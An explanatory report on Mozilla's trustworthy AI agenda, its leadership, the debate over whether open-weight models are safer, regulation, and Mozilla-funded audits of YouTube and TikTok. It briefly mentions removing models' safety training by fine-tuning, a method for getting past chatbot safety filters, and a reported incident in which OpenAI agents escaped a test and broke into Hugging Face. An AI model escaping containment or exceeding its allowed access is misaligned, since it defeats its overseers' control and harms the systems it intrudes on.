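# Mozilla's trustworthy AI agenda and the people who lead it

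## What did Mozilla mean by trustworthy AI, and who leads the work?

Mozilla is the group of non-profit and commercial organisations behind the web browser Firefox. It began in 1998 as an open source project, writing software that anyone may use, study, change and share, and its stated mission is to keep the internet open. In 2019 its charity, the Mozilla Foundation, shifted the focus of its campaigns, research and grants to artificial intelligence (AI). Mark Surman, then the Foundation's executive director, led this shift, with the goal of "trustworthy AI". Mozilla defines this as AI that people build and use in ways that support agency and accountability. Agency is people's control over how AI systems treat them and their data. Accountability means holding companies responsible when their AI systems discriminate, abuse data or make people unsafe.

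### Who owns and pays for what

The Mozilla Corporation makes Firefox. The Mozilla Foundation gives grants and fellowships. Mozilla Ventures invests in start-ups, and Mozilla.ai makes open source AI tools for software developers. Two smaller bodies are MZLA, which makes the email program Thunderbird, and the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing data.

In 2026 a new non-profit called Mozilla.org took over the companies and the Mozilla trademarks from the Foundation, and it has been fully operational since June. According to Mozilla's public wiki, Mozilla.org sets the group's long-term strategy, decides where its capital goes and pays the Foundation an annual operating grant. The Foundation still controls Mozilla.org because it appoints most of its board. Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we* likens Mozilla.org to a "strategic endowment".

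This is why Firefox income matters to the AI work. When Mozilla announced new leaders in 2025, it called Firefox the core of what it does and acknowledged "major headwinds" in its finances. It hoped to add income from advertising that respects privacy and from online fundraising, and to use open source AI to keep its products relevant. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Mozilla Names Anthony Enzor-DeMeo CEO as Firefox Strategy Shifts Toward AI*, the Corporation's current chief executive also wants to earn more from sources other than search. Search companies pay browser makers to be the default search engine. If the browser shrinks before the new income arrives, Mozilla will have less money for grants, start-ups and Mozilla.ai.

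### Who has led what

Surman was the Foundation's executive director for 15 years. In 2024 he left that job to become its full-time president, and he is now president of Mozilla as a whole. His successor at the Foundation is Nabiha Syed, a media lawyer who had run The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology. Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced her appointment on 15 May, said she would start on 1 July, and valued the Foundation's programmes at $30 million a year. She has since changed how the Foundation spends its money.

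The Corporation has had three chief executives in under two years. Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, stepped down in February 2024, stayed on as executive chair, and left the boards of the Corporation and the Foundation in 2025. Laura Chambers replaced her as interim chief executive. On 16 December 2025 the company named Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who had joined in 2024 to run Firefox, as Chambers's successor, and Chambers returned to the Corporation's board, Bloomberg Government reported in *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025).

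Raffi Krikorian, an engineer who had worked at Twitter and Uber, is chief technology officer for the whole group. He joined the Foundation's board in 2023 and became chair of Mozilla.ai's board in 2025. He was still chief technology officer of the philanthropic organisation Emerson Collective when he became chair, so he took his present job later. Mohamed Nanabhay runs Mozilla Ventures.

In late November 2026, Mozilla's leadership page still listed Surman, Syed, Enzor-DeMeo, Krikorian and Nanabhay in these posts. It had no entry for a head of Mozilla.ai, though the omission may not be significant. Mozilla's wiki lists John Dickerson as that company's chief executive.

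### The 2020 plan

From 2016 the Foundation had campaigned for "internet health", a very broad aim. It concluded from a 2018 evaluation that it needed a more specific one, according to Mozilla's *Foundation* wiki page. Staff spent 2019 talking to experts, reading, and trying out campaigns about AI. In May 2020 they published a draft paper as a "request for comment", a format that internet engineers use to settle technical standards. The final version, *Creating Trustworthy AI*, came out in December 2020. In response to the comments, it defined "AI" and "consumer technology" more sharply and gave racial justice a larger place. Mozilla described the paper as "more like an action plan" than a piece of research, and said it was focusing its yearly movement-building spending of $20 million or more on the topic.

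Mozilla Foundation took the term "trustworthy AI" from an expert group advising the European Union, and defined it as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and built with accountability, agency and well-being in mind. To meet the "demonstrably" part of that definition, a company would probably have to let outsiders check its systems.

The paper defines AI very broadly, from simple automation to complex machine learning and the people who maintain it. But it covers only consumer technology, meaning social media, search, ride sharing, smart home devices, and the software that lenders and employers use to judge applicants. It leaves out government surveillance, facial recognition by police, and autonomous weapons. The reasoning was that new technology often becomes normal in consumer products before governments adopt it, so pressure on consumer products should also influence government use.

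They sorted the problems with AI into seven groups (Mozilla's launch announcement counts eight):

- Monopoly and centralisation: only a few companies can afford to build AI.
- Data privacy and governance: developers collect and share people's data invasively.
- Bias and discrimination: systems reproduce the prejudices in their data and design.
- Accountability and transparency: companies hide how their systems work, so outsiders struggle to hold them responsible.
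- Industry norms: companies ship products fast without questioning the values they have built in.
- Exploitation of workers and the environment: AI uses a great deal of energy and of hidden, badly paid labour.
- Safety and security: attackers can exploit AI systems.

"Safety" in this list refers to the threat from attackers. The seven items do not include the possibility of developers losing control of an AI system, which became a large part of the public debate three years later.

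The two principles address these problems at different times. In Mozilla's *Request for comment*, which accompanied the draft, Surman described agency as something builders put into a product beforehand and accountability as a way to react when things go wrong. For example, the maker of a smart speaker gives the owner agency by letting them see and delete every recording, while a regulator holds the maker accountable by fining it for secretly keeping recordings. Mozilla wanted both because good design will not stop a company that means to abuse data, and a fine comes after the harm.

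The paper then turns the principles into a theory of change, which is a map of the steps that should lead from the present to the goal. Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* has four medium-term outcomes:

1. The people who build AI increasingly use trustworthy AI guidelines and technologies.
2. Early adopters increasingly take up trustworthy AI products and services.
3. Consumers choose trustworthy products where these exist and demand them where they don't.
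4. Governments and others use new and existing laws to make AI more trustworthy.

The writers held, for understandable reasons, that success needs progress on all four. Consumers can't choose a product that nobody has built. A start-up that builds one will struggle if no law stops its rivals from hoarding data. And a law that restrains the large companies does little for people who have no alternative to their products. But the claim that all four are necessary is much stronger than the claim that they help one another, and Mozilla supported the stronger claim with only one case from its own past.

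### How well the Firefox story fits

The case is the fall of Internet Explorer, the browser Microsoft bundled with Windows. According to Mozilla, all four things happened in the early 2000s. Regulators restrained Microsoft, and open source developers created Firefox around common web standards. Web developers adopted those standards and built applications such as Gmail and Facebook that ran in any browser. Consumers flocked to the new browsers and applications, and control of the web returned to the public.

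One success with all four present shows at most that the four together were enough. Showing that each is necessary would take cases where one was missing and the effort failed. Browsers on the iPhone come close to such a case. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let rival browsers run on their own engines (the engine is the part that turns code into a visible page). Yet more than two and a half years after the act took effect, no browser maker had been able to move its EU users from Apple's engine to its own, according to Open Web Advocacy's *Let browsers compete on iOS*, an open letter from late 2026. The group campaigns in this dispute, and it blames technical and legal barriers that Apple put up. Still, both the rival engines and the law exist, and people in Europe can't use those engines on their iPhones. That fits Mozilla's view that a law alone isn't enough. It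 also suggests that the four are not equally important, because the letter's signatories ask only for enforcement.

The larger problem is that the public did not keep control of the web for long after Microsoft lost it. Open standards cleared the way for the next group of dominant companies. Google's Chrome now dominates the browser market, and Firefox has stagnated at 3 to 4 percent of desktop use worldwide, according to heise online's *Mozilla Reorganizes Firefox Leadership and Focuses on AI*. Mozilla cited Gmail and Facebook as products of the open web, but in the run-up to the paper it was campaigning against the way Facebook and YouTube, which shares an owner with Gmail, used AI.

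Entering the AI market also costs more than entering the browser market did. A modest organisation could write a good browser and give it away. Surman, Bdeir and colleagues note in *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, Mozilla's 2024 status report, that chips for training AI cost up to $30,000 each and that a leading model needed thousands of them. Consumers also have less choice. Anyone could download Firefox in a few minutes, but a person applying for a loan or a job cannot choose the software that scores the application, and the 2020 paper expressly covers such software.

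So the story supports the fairly modest conclusion that law, open software and public demand can together break a monopoly. It gives little reason to expect that the result will last, or that the same combination is affordable in AI. Mozilla still makes the comparison, and its strategy for 2026 to 2028 is to "do for AI what we did for the web".

### What changed in 2024

By the time of the status report, ChatGPT had made AI widely known, and the debate had shifted to who should be allowed to have the most powerful models. Readers need three terms to follow that debate. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and it can't run without them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and training code.

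Surman and colleagues kept the two principles and the four areas of work, which they now called levers. They added that they had "come to believe" that open source approaches and broad market access are key ingredients of agency and accountability. Their reasons were mostly about power. Leading companies had stopped publishing their research and begun selling access to models that outsiders could not examine, and large technology companies were buying influence over the newer laboratories by investing in them. Outsiders can find a model's faults if they can inspect and modify it, and the public has alternatives if small companies can enter the market.

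They did not think openness was enough. They warned that companies can capture open source for their own ends. Their example of the risk was Mistral 7B, a model that the French start-up Mistral released in September 2023 without filters, so users could get bomb-making instructions from it. They still believed that openness makes AI safer on balance, which many safety researchers dispute.

The report also set out Mozilla's position in the public debate over AI. It described one camp that wants no restrictions on the technology and another that wants to constrain it for fear that it threatens humanity's existence. The writers called themselves "AI realists", meaning that they were cautiously optimistic and concerned first with present harms such as bias, discrimination and job loss. They complained that makers of closed models were pointing lawmakers to "hypothetical catastrophic threats" at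 the expense of harms already happening, and they expected openness to reduce both kinds of harm.

They found mixed progress on the four levers. Governments had begun to act, and the public had become more sceptical. Open models were multiplying but had not reached the mainstream, and there was no wave of consumer products that gave people a real choice. Meanwhile, AI had become more closed and more concentrated. The 2020 theory predicts this outcome when there is progress on only some of the levers. But we would also expect it if the plan had made very little difference, and nothing in the plan helps distinguish between the two explanations.

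The difficulty comes from how Mozilla wrote the four outcomes. None has a starting figure, a target or a date, and two depend on the word "increasingly". Much of the progress in the status report is therefore a count of activity: $2.7 million for 33 institutions that teach responsible computing, more than 50 fellows since 2019, and over 500,000 people who took part in campaigns since 2021.

Some entries come closer to results. Slack added a way to block other users after a Mozilla-led campaign. A car industry association called for a federal US privacy law after Mozilla published damning reviews of cars' privacy. In September 2023, after years of pressure from Mozilla, YouTube said it would give civil society researchers access to data. But the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to open data to researchers, had begun to apply to YouTube only the month before.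 The report does not separate the campaign's effect from the law's.

Mozilla had also said from the start that no single organisation could carry out the plan. That was sensible, but it means that even if all four outcomes came about, the plan provides no way to tell how much Mozilla contributed. A usable measure would have been something like the share of popular AI products that pass a fixed privacy test, recorded in 2020 and each year after.

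## Does openness make AI safer? Mozilla's case and the objections

Mozilla's leaders first argued publicly that openness makes AI safer in late October 2023, just before the UK's AI Safety Summit. Governments and AI companies met there to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. According to *Openness as Antidote*, from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, Surman drafted an open letter with Camille François of Columbia and Ayah Bdeir, then at Mozilla. A week later, in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), Surman and a co-author explained that the letter came from a worry that some people were using the fear of human extinction to propose rules that would shut down open source AI.

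Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* admits that open models carry risks, but argues that people abuse closed models too and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It calls the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also argues that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition.

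The letter collected 1,821 signatures from people who rarely agree. Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta signed, as did three people from Mistral. So did critics of the large technology companies, such as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. Syed and Krikorian signed too, before either took their present job. Because the coalition was so wide, the letter left open the hardest question, whether some models are too dangerous to release at all. The signatories acknowledge "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released".

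### People abuse closed models too

This claim is true, but it shows only that closed models are unsafe, not that open ones are equally safe. When someone misuses a closed model, the company that runs it can notice, block the account and change the model, whereas nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them.

Safeguards inside an open model are also easy to remove. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe this as cheap and easy. They add that users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Licences offer little protection either. Meta's terms forbade military use, yet its models were allegedly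 used in Chinese military work.

Mozilla's main answer is marginal risk, the extra danger a released model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test for it in February 2024, which Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, summarise in six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
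2. Work out how large it is without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences cope.
4. Give evidence of the danger that releasing the weights adds.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

If an ordinary web search turns up the same bomb-making instructions that users got from Mistral 7B, the model's release added little risk. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of open models' risks and found that many lacked evidence that the models added to existing risks.

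This is a sensible way to think about any single release, but it has two weaknesses. The finding is from early 2024, when models could do far less, so it is weak evidence about a model that can break into computer networks. The baseline also rises with each release, so once one capable open model is out, the next adds only slightly to the danger. Every release in a long series could therefore pass the test while the total risk grows a great deal.

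Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian (2026), argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a laboratory can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people it fears "were never customers". Many developers of the strongest open models are outside the reach of US law anyway. But an attacker who can't download a good enough model has to become a laboratory's customer, and the laboratory can then monitor them and cut them off. So Krikorian's argument works only where an open model is already as capable as the closed one.

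### How long a closed lead lasts

Mozilla has tried to measure this in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), whose second edition came out in September. Krikorian's team combined public benchmarks, price lists and traffic figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. The team also used a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers by the research firm SlashData, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*.

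On 1 September the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and cost 60 percent as much. The top four models were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla also used data on how long a software task each model can finish to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones, and got about 4.4 months. Epoch AI, a research group that Mozilla doesn't control, used its own index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

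The average covers some large differences between tests. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was half a point behind a leading closed model on a test of work in a computer terminal. On expert-graded professional work it trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means Fable 5 would win about 63 percent of head-to-head comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a very long text, a closed model from Google scored 89 percent and an open one from DeepSeek scored 41 percent. Model makers ran most of these tests themselves. The comparison probably understates the closed laboratories' lead, since outsiders can't score models that a laboratory hasn't released.

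Mozilla rightly presents the small gap between open and closed models as good for competition. In the safety debate, the gap supports both sides. If a dangerous ability appears in a closed model and becomes downloadable about four months later, restricting the closed model delays access by only a few months. But those months may be valuable to defenders, and if open models are nearly as capable as closed ones, they are nearly as dangerous too. Mozilla can't easily claim both that open models have caught up and that releasing them adds little risk.

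### Reading weights is not like reading code

The claim about public scrutiny comes from open source software, where a programmer can read the source code, find a mistake, fix it and send everyone the correction. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. Basdevant and colleagues, who include Surman and several others from Mozilla, concede much of this. They ask whether a model's "source code" is really its training data, and note that there is no simple way to remove a piece of information from a trained model without retraining it. When someone does find a fault, people who have already downloaded the model may keep using the faulty version.

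With access to a model's weights, outside researchers can still do work that they can't do through a paid interface. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Gemma Scope, a set of published tools for looking inside one of Google's open models. It also mentions the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which some safety measurements need and some closed providers withhold.

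Surman gave the US Senate another example in *AI Insight Forum* (2023). Researchers had used open models to develop a method for testing the safety filters of popular closed chatbots. He offered this as proof that open models make closed ones easier to audit. But the method worked by getting past the filters, so an attacker could use it as well. Public scrutiny reveals faults to everyone, so it improves safety only if defenders fix those faults before attackers exploit them.

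### What counts as open

The argument is harder to follow because people use "open" to mean very different things. In July 2023 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, objected that the licence for Meta's Llama 2 was not open source. The following year it published a definition of open source AI, under which a system either qualifies or doesn't. To qualify, the system must give people the same freedoms as open source software, and its developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build something equivalent. Some researchers instead score each model, and others place it on a scale from fully closed to fully open.

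Mozilla and Columbia brought together more than 40 people in February 2024 to sort this out, at the first Columbia Convening. Their framework describes an AI system piece by piece. A model has data, code and weights, each of which a developer can release more or less openly. The rest of the system includes the user interface, the operator's instructions to the model, and the hardware. The framework also covers each piece's documentation, licence and safeguards. *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science journal, published a version in 2026. In *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, a Mozilla post about the framework, Surman stresses that it prescribes no correct level of openness.

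Kimi K3 shows how the framework works:

- **Weights:** open, because anyone can download them.
- **Data:** almost certainly closed. Mozilla's September report covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for.
- **Documentation:** partial. Moonshot published benchmark scores, but it ran many of the tests itself.
- **Safeguards:** these depend on who runs the model. Moonshot can filter requests on its own service, while someone who downloads K3 decides whether to have any filter at all.

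So K3 is an open-weight model and very probably not open source AI. Outsiders can test how it behaves but can't check what Moonshot trained it on. They can do both with OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024 with its full data, training code and logs.

The entry on safeguards matters most to this debate. Basdevant and colleagues argue that safety belongs to the whole system and can't be judged from the model alone. Krikorian gives the example of two developers who take the same open model, one to build a scam-call operation and the other to build a nurse's advice line. Because the software around the model makes the difference, Mozilla wants the safeguards there.

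This is good advice for the developer of the advice line, but it doesn't stop the scammer, who controls the surrounding software and will leave the safeguards out. A closed provider can at least impose a filter on both.

The second Columbia Convening, held in San Francisco in November 2024, focused on safety, and its proceedings have the same limit. More than 45 participants considered accidents, premature deployment and misuse by people with little skill, but largely left out attacks by skilled, motivated adversaries. François and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the public debate neglects ordinary failures, such as medical transcription tools that invent treatments. They are probably right about the neglect, but most critics of open weights worry about skilled adversaries, and the proceedings don't address that concern.

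The participants also acknowledged what open models lack. Most closed models come with content filters, while developers using open models have to assemble their own from tools that often don't work together. The participants found too few safety tests for languages other than English and for images and sound, and weak defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads.

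### Firefox and Hugging Face

The best recent evidence on whether AI helps defenders came from Mozilla's own browser, Firefox, but it involved a closed model. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including Mozilla, because the model was skilled at hacking. On 21 April 2026, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found. An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 such fixes.

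Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how engineers pointed the model at one part of the code, told it there was a bug there, and asked for a test case that triggered it. The test case matters because software projects used to receive plausible AI-generated reports of bugs that didn't exist. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, though an attacker would usually need to combine several to take over the browser. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

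Mozilla concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". The company had found no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it argued that the number of bugs is finite. If bugs become easy to find, attackers lose the advantage of needing to find only one.

The result is awkward for Mozilla's case for openness. Two of the bugs Mozilla described had survived for 15 and 20 years in code that anyone could read. Openness allowed scrutiny, but it took a very capable model to find those bugs. Mozilla also got to use that model before attackers did, because Anthropic had held it back. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos can carry out multi-stage network attacks by itself, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have searched Firefox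 for the same 271 bugs that day.

But Anthropic chose who got the head start. It included Mozilla, which had over 100 people to write and review the fixes. A small volunteer project would probably have had neither the head start nor the staff.

An incident in July 2026 supports the case for open models more directly. Agents from OpenAI, a closed laboratory, escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. Columbia IGP reports that Hugging Face couldn't work out the extent of the intrusion or contain it with closed American models, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face needed a model that no other company could switch off or limit.

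### Who gains from regulation

The signatories' remaining claim is about power. Surman told the Senate in November 2023 that regulation was necessary, but that requiring a licence to develop AI would turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers. This is a strong objection to licensing and bans, but a weaker one to the proposals that serious critics of open weights now make.

Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, want release to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models would stay open. For a model above a danger threshold, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as medical databases share patients' records. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. As an example of why voluntary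 rules fail, they note that in 2025 Anthropic put extra restrictions on a model it considered risky, while DeepSeek freely published one with better scores on general benchmarks.

In July 2026 Anthropic said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones are a public good. It wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as its developers intend. It disputes that wide access necessarily favours defenders, arguing that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccinating the public takes years. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, but the tests would apply to its own products too, and it would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities.

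Mozilla is closer to this position than the public quarrel suggests. Surman told the Senate that making all projects meet "minimum criteria of responsible release" is different from banning open source. Mozilla and Anthropic's main disagreement would be over a model that is safe enough behind a monitored service but fails once testers remove its safeguards. Under an equal test, the closed version could be released but the open one could not. Mozilla would see this as the concentration of power it warned about, while Anthropic would say the test had worked.

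### What Mozilla asked governments for

While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Mozilla Foundation asked for lighter duties for open source developers but opposed any blanket exemption. It wanted only releases under licences without restrictions on use to qualify. It also wanted the law to list the components that a developer must publish, and suggested including the training data.

The final Act follows much of this. Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open licence, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use, don't have to prepare the technical documentation required of other developers. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. So Mozilla got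 a conditional exemption, but a developer can qualify without publishing the training data itself. Other open source groups lobbied for similar changes, so Mozilla's own influence is hard to isolate.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised a letter to the department with nearly 50 signatories (Mozilla, 2024). The signatories asked the department to judge open models by marginal risk and to regulate applications more than models. This doesn't fit well with what Surman had told the Senate four months earlier, when he warned against regulating only applications because some faults are "baked into" the model. Mozilla also argued in its own submission that openness helps competition, research and accountability.

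That July the department's telecommunications agency recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. That was close to Mozilla's position, though the agency left more room for later restrictions. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

The question returned after the Hugging Face break-in, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026 Mozilla signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against premature restrictions. One version has 25 names, and Krikorian counted 35 companies a week later. They included Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, so Mozilla was now making its case against concentrated power alongside some of the industry's most powerful companies.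 Krikorian acknowledged that Mozilla doesn't always agree with them. By September, according to Krikorian, Washington had debated a ban and decided against one.

The letter concedes more than the 2023 statement did. Its signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of them on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Yet they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, so a rule that applies only after harm is demonstrated comes too late. This is the best argument for testing the most capable models before release.

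## How has the Mozilla Foundation paid for scrutiny of AI, and what changed under Nabiha Syed?

Few outsiders can test a model before its developer releases it. The Mozilla Foundation has mostly paid for scrutiny of AI systems that companies already use on the public. Much of this work consists of algorithmic audits, which systematically test what an automated system does to people. Auditors often work without the company's help, so they need money, tools and a way to get data.

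### Fellowships and the Technology Fund

The Foundation also pays individuals through fellowships. In October 2026 it opened applications for ten fellowships covering 2027 and 2028, with $125,000 in funding, apparently for each fellow, according to Opportunities For Africans' *The Mozilla Foundation's Fellowship 2027/2028 for innovators worldwide ($125,000 in funding)* (2026). One earlier fellow, the Kenyan journalist Odanga Madung, investigated election disinformation on TikTok in Kenya. He told Fortune (2023) that people running disinformation campaigns on TikTok don't have to build an audience first, because the app picks videos by how much people engage with them, regardless of who posted them.

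Two other fellows shaped the Foundation's work on audits. Deborah Raji developed and led its Open Source Audit Tooling project, which tried to bring auditors together around shared tools. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, audits the datasets that developers use to train AI. Both helped design one round of the Mozilla Technology Fund, which paid for open source projects, as Jayasuriya (2024), in *What's Ahead*, recounts. The fund awarded more than $1 million in three rounds:

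- **2022, bias and transparency:** $300,000, which went to five projects.
- **2023, tools for auditing AI:** up to $50,000 each for eight projects.
- **2024, AI and the environment:** $50,000 each for ten projects.

The best-documented result comes from the first round. A group now called AI Forensics used its $50,000 to build the TikTok Observatory, which collected data on what TikTok showed its users. Less than a month after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the group reported that TikTok was blocking 95 percent of content for users in Russia. US senators drew on its second report when they wrote to TikTok's chief executive, and Jayasuriya (2024), in *Impact Story*, credits the group with getting TikTok to change its behaviour. This account comes from the funder and the grantee, who both benefit from the credit, but it is still much more informative than a count of grants because it describes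 a change in a specific company's behaviour.

The 2023 round focused most clearly on accountability. Its projects included Gigbox, which helps people who work through apps such as Uber and DoorDash pool their data to find out how the apps' algorithms affect them (Mozilla Foundation, 2023). Another project collected screening reports from renters whom landlords had turned down. Renters can't choose the software that screens them, so an outside audit may be their only way to challenge it. A Finnish group, Check First, looked for disinformation in what Google News, Twitter and YouTube recommended in eight French-speaking countries and regions.

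In 2024 the fund moved away from auditing. Several of that year's projects used AI to track air pollution, methane leaks or mining in the Amazon, and two others measured the energy use or carbon footprint of software. Most of these projects applied AI to a problem rather than checking someone else's system. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Technology Fund (MTF)* page lists no later round.

### Joint funds with other foundations

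On 1 November 2023 Mozilla joined nine other philanthropies in a $200 million initiative that Vice President Kamala Harris helped lead. Mozilla Foundation (2023) listed five areas for the money: democracy, AI in the public interest, workers, the accountability of AI companies, and international rules. The announcement did not give Mozilla's share, the size of individual grants or the number of recipients. Mozilla said only that it would continue projects it already ran, including Raji's, so it's hard to know how much of the $200 million was new money, or to credit any result to the coalition.

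The Mozilla Foundation is also one of the ten founders of Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation, another founder. The coalition launched in October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years. Six of its members, including Mozilla, had also joined the 2023 initiative. Members make some grants themselves and others through a pooled fund, whose first grants were planned for 2026. Mozilla must be a junior partner, because the commitment averages $100 million a year, more than three times the Mozilla Foundation's whole annual budget when Syed was appointed.

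Syed told Associated Press (2025) that the people who create the future "shan't be a few leaders in Silicon Valley".

### Volunteers audit YouTube

The Foundation also ran its own audits, the largest of them on YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which chooses videos for each viewer. YouTube did not give outsiders the data to study it, so in 2020 Mozilla asked viewers to donate theirs.

For Mozilla Foundation's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), volunteers installed RegretsReporter, an extension for Firefox and Chrome. When they regretted watching a video, they clicked a button and filled in a form. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Each time, Mozilla received details of the video and of how the volunteer had reached it. Volunteers could also share up to five YouTube pages they had loaded beforehand. The extension counted how many videos each person watched, so Mozilla could work out how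 often regrets happened.

Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people installed the extension, but only 1,662 of them sent reports, for a total of 3,362. Research assistants from the University of Exeter assessed about a third of these against YouTube's own rules. From their work, Mozilla estimated that 12 percent of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube or recommended by it under those rules.

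Mozilla's headline figure was that 71 percent of the reports concerned videos YouTube had recommended. YouTube has said that recommendations drive about 70 percent of viewing time, so we would expect about that share of reports to concern recommended videos even if those videos were no worse than the rest.

The comparison with searches is better evidence. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they reached through recommendations and 9.6 of every 10,000 they reached by searching. Recommended videos were therefore about 45 percent more likely to be reported (Mozilla says 40), though volunteers still reported only about one in 720 of them. The reporting rate was also about 60 percent higher in countries where English isn't the main language. Mozilla suspected that YouTube polices other languages less well, but acknowledged that people in different countries may report differently.

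Mozilla acknowledged limits in its method. The volunteers were not a random sample, and people who install a tool for reporting bad videos probably look out for them. Because the study did not define "regret", volunteers may have reported videos for quite different reasons. The study also couldn't show why YouTube recommended any particular video. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, since people who search for something know roughly what they will get and may regret it less however good the algorithm is.

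Google, which owns YouTube, pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Mozilla disclosed the relationship, and the study is some evidence that the money had not stopped it from criticizing Google.

### Do YouTube's buttons work?

The second study, in 2022, was much stronger because it was a randomised experiment. YouTube tells viewers they can improve their recommendations with controls such as "Dislike" and "Not interested". Mozilla's extension added a single "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing it sent YouTube a different real signal for each of four groups of volunteers, and sent nothing for a control group. Mozilla assigned people to groups at random and these five groups saw the same button, so differences in what YouTube recommended to them afterwards should come from the signals. A sixth group saw no button.

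According to Mozilla Foundation's *Quantitative study*, 22,722 people took part between December 2021 and June 2022, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video. Mozilla called a later recommendation "bad" if it was too similar to a video the person had rejected. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of rejected and recommended videos, and a machine learning model estimated the similarity of the rest of the 163 million pairs.

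Mozilla Foundation's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented:

- Don't recommend channel: 43 percent
- Remove from watch history: 29 percent
- Dislike: 12 percent
- Not interested: 11 percent

Mozilla concluded that the controls don't really work, but bad recommendations were rare to begin with. Mozilla Foundation's *Meager and inadequate* reports that they made up about 2.3 percent of all recommendations in the control group. If the best control worked equally well everywhere, it would cut them from 23 in every 1,000 recommendations to about 13. It may not work equally well, because the percentages in the list come from hand-checked pairs that Mozilla had mostly picked with the help of its model, and these contained far more bad recommendations than usual.

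A YouTube spokesperson replied, in a statement carried by 9to5Google, that the controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since this could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had ignored how the system works. This is a reasonable objection to Mozilla's measure, which counts any later video on a similar subject as a failure. But it doesn't explain why some people who pressed "Don't recommend channel" kept getting videos from that channel. Those videos made up about 0.1 percent of their later recommendations, compared with 0.4 percent in the control group.

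In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) tested YouTube's controls with automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right, and then used a single control repeatedly. "Not interested", the weakest control in Mozilla's experiment, worked best in this one, removing 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the controls had much effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing.

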